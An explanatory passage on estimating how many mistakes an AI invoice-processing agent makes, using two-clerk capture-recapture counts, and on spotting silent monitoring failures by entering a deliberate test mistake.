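Complaints are no better, because many mistakes go unnoticed. If the agent makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 invoices and people notice only five, its success rate will look like 99.75% instead of 99%. For this reason, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the harm recorded in incident databases as a lower bound.

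Clerks miss mistakes too, but the company can estimate how many by having two clerks check the same sample independently. Suppose the first finds 12 mistakes, the second finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The second clerk caught eight of the first clerk's 12, or two-thirds. If the second clerk catches two-thirds of all mistakes, there are 15 in total. The two clerks found 14 between them, so they both missed one. The real total will be higher if some mistakes are hard for anyone to spot.

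The monitoring can also break without anyone noticing, as it did in the incidents that *Evaluation Blindness* classifies. If a software update stopped the company's system from recording corrections, the agent would appear perfect. An agent that is 99% accurate has a 13% chance of getting all 200 sampled invoices right in a month, and about a one-in-400 chance of doing so three months in a row. So after three perfect months, the company should enter a deliberate mistake and check whether it shows up in the figures.
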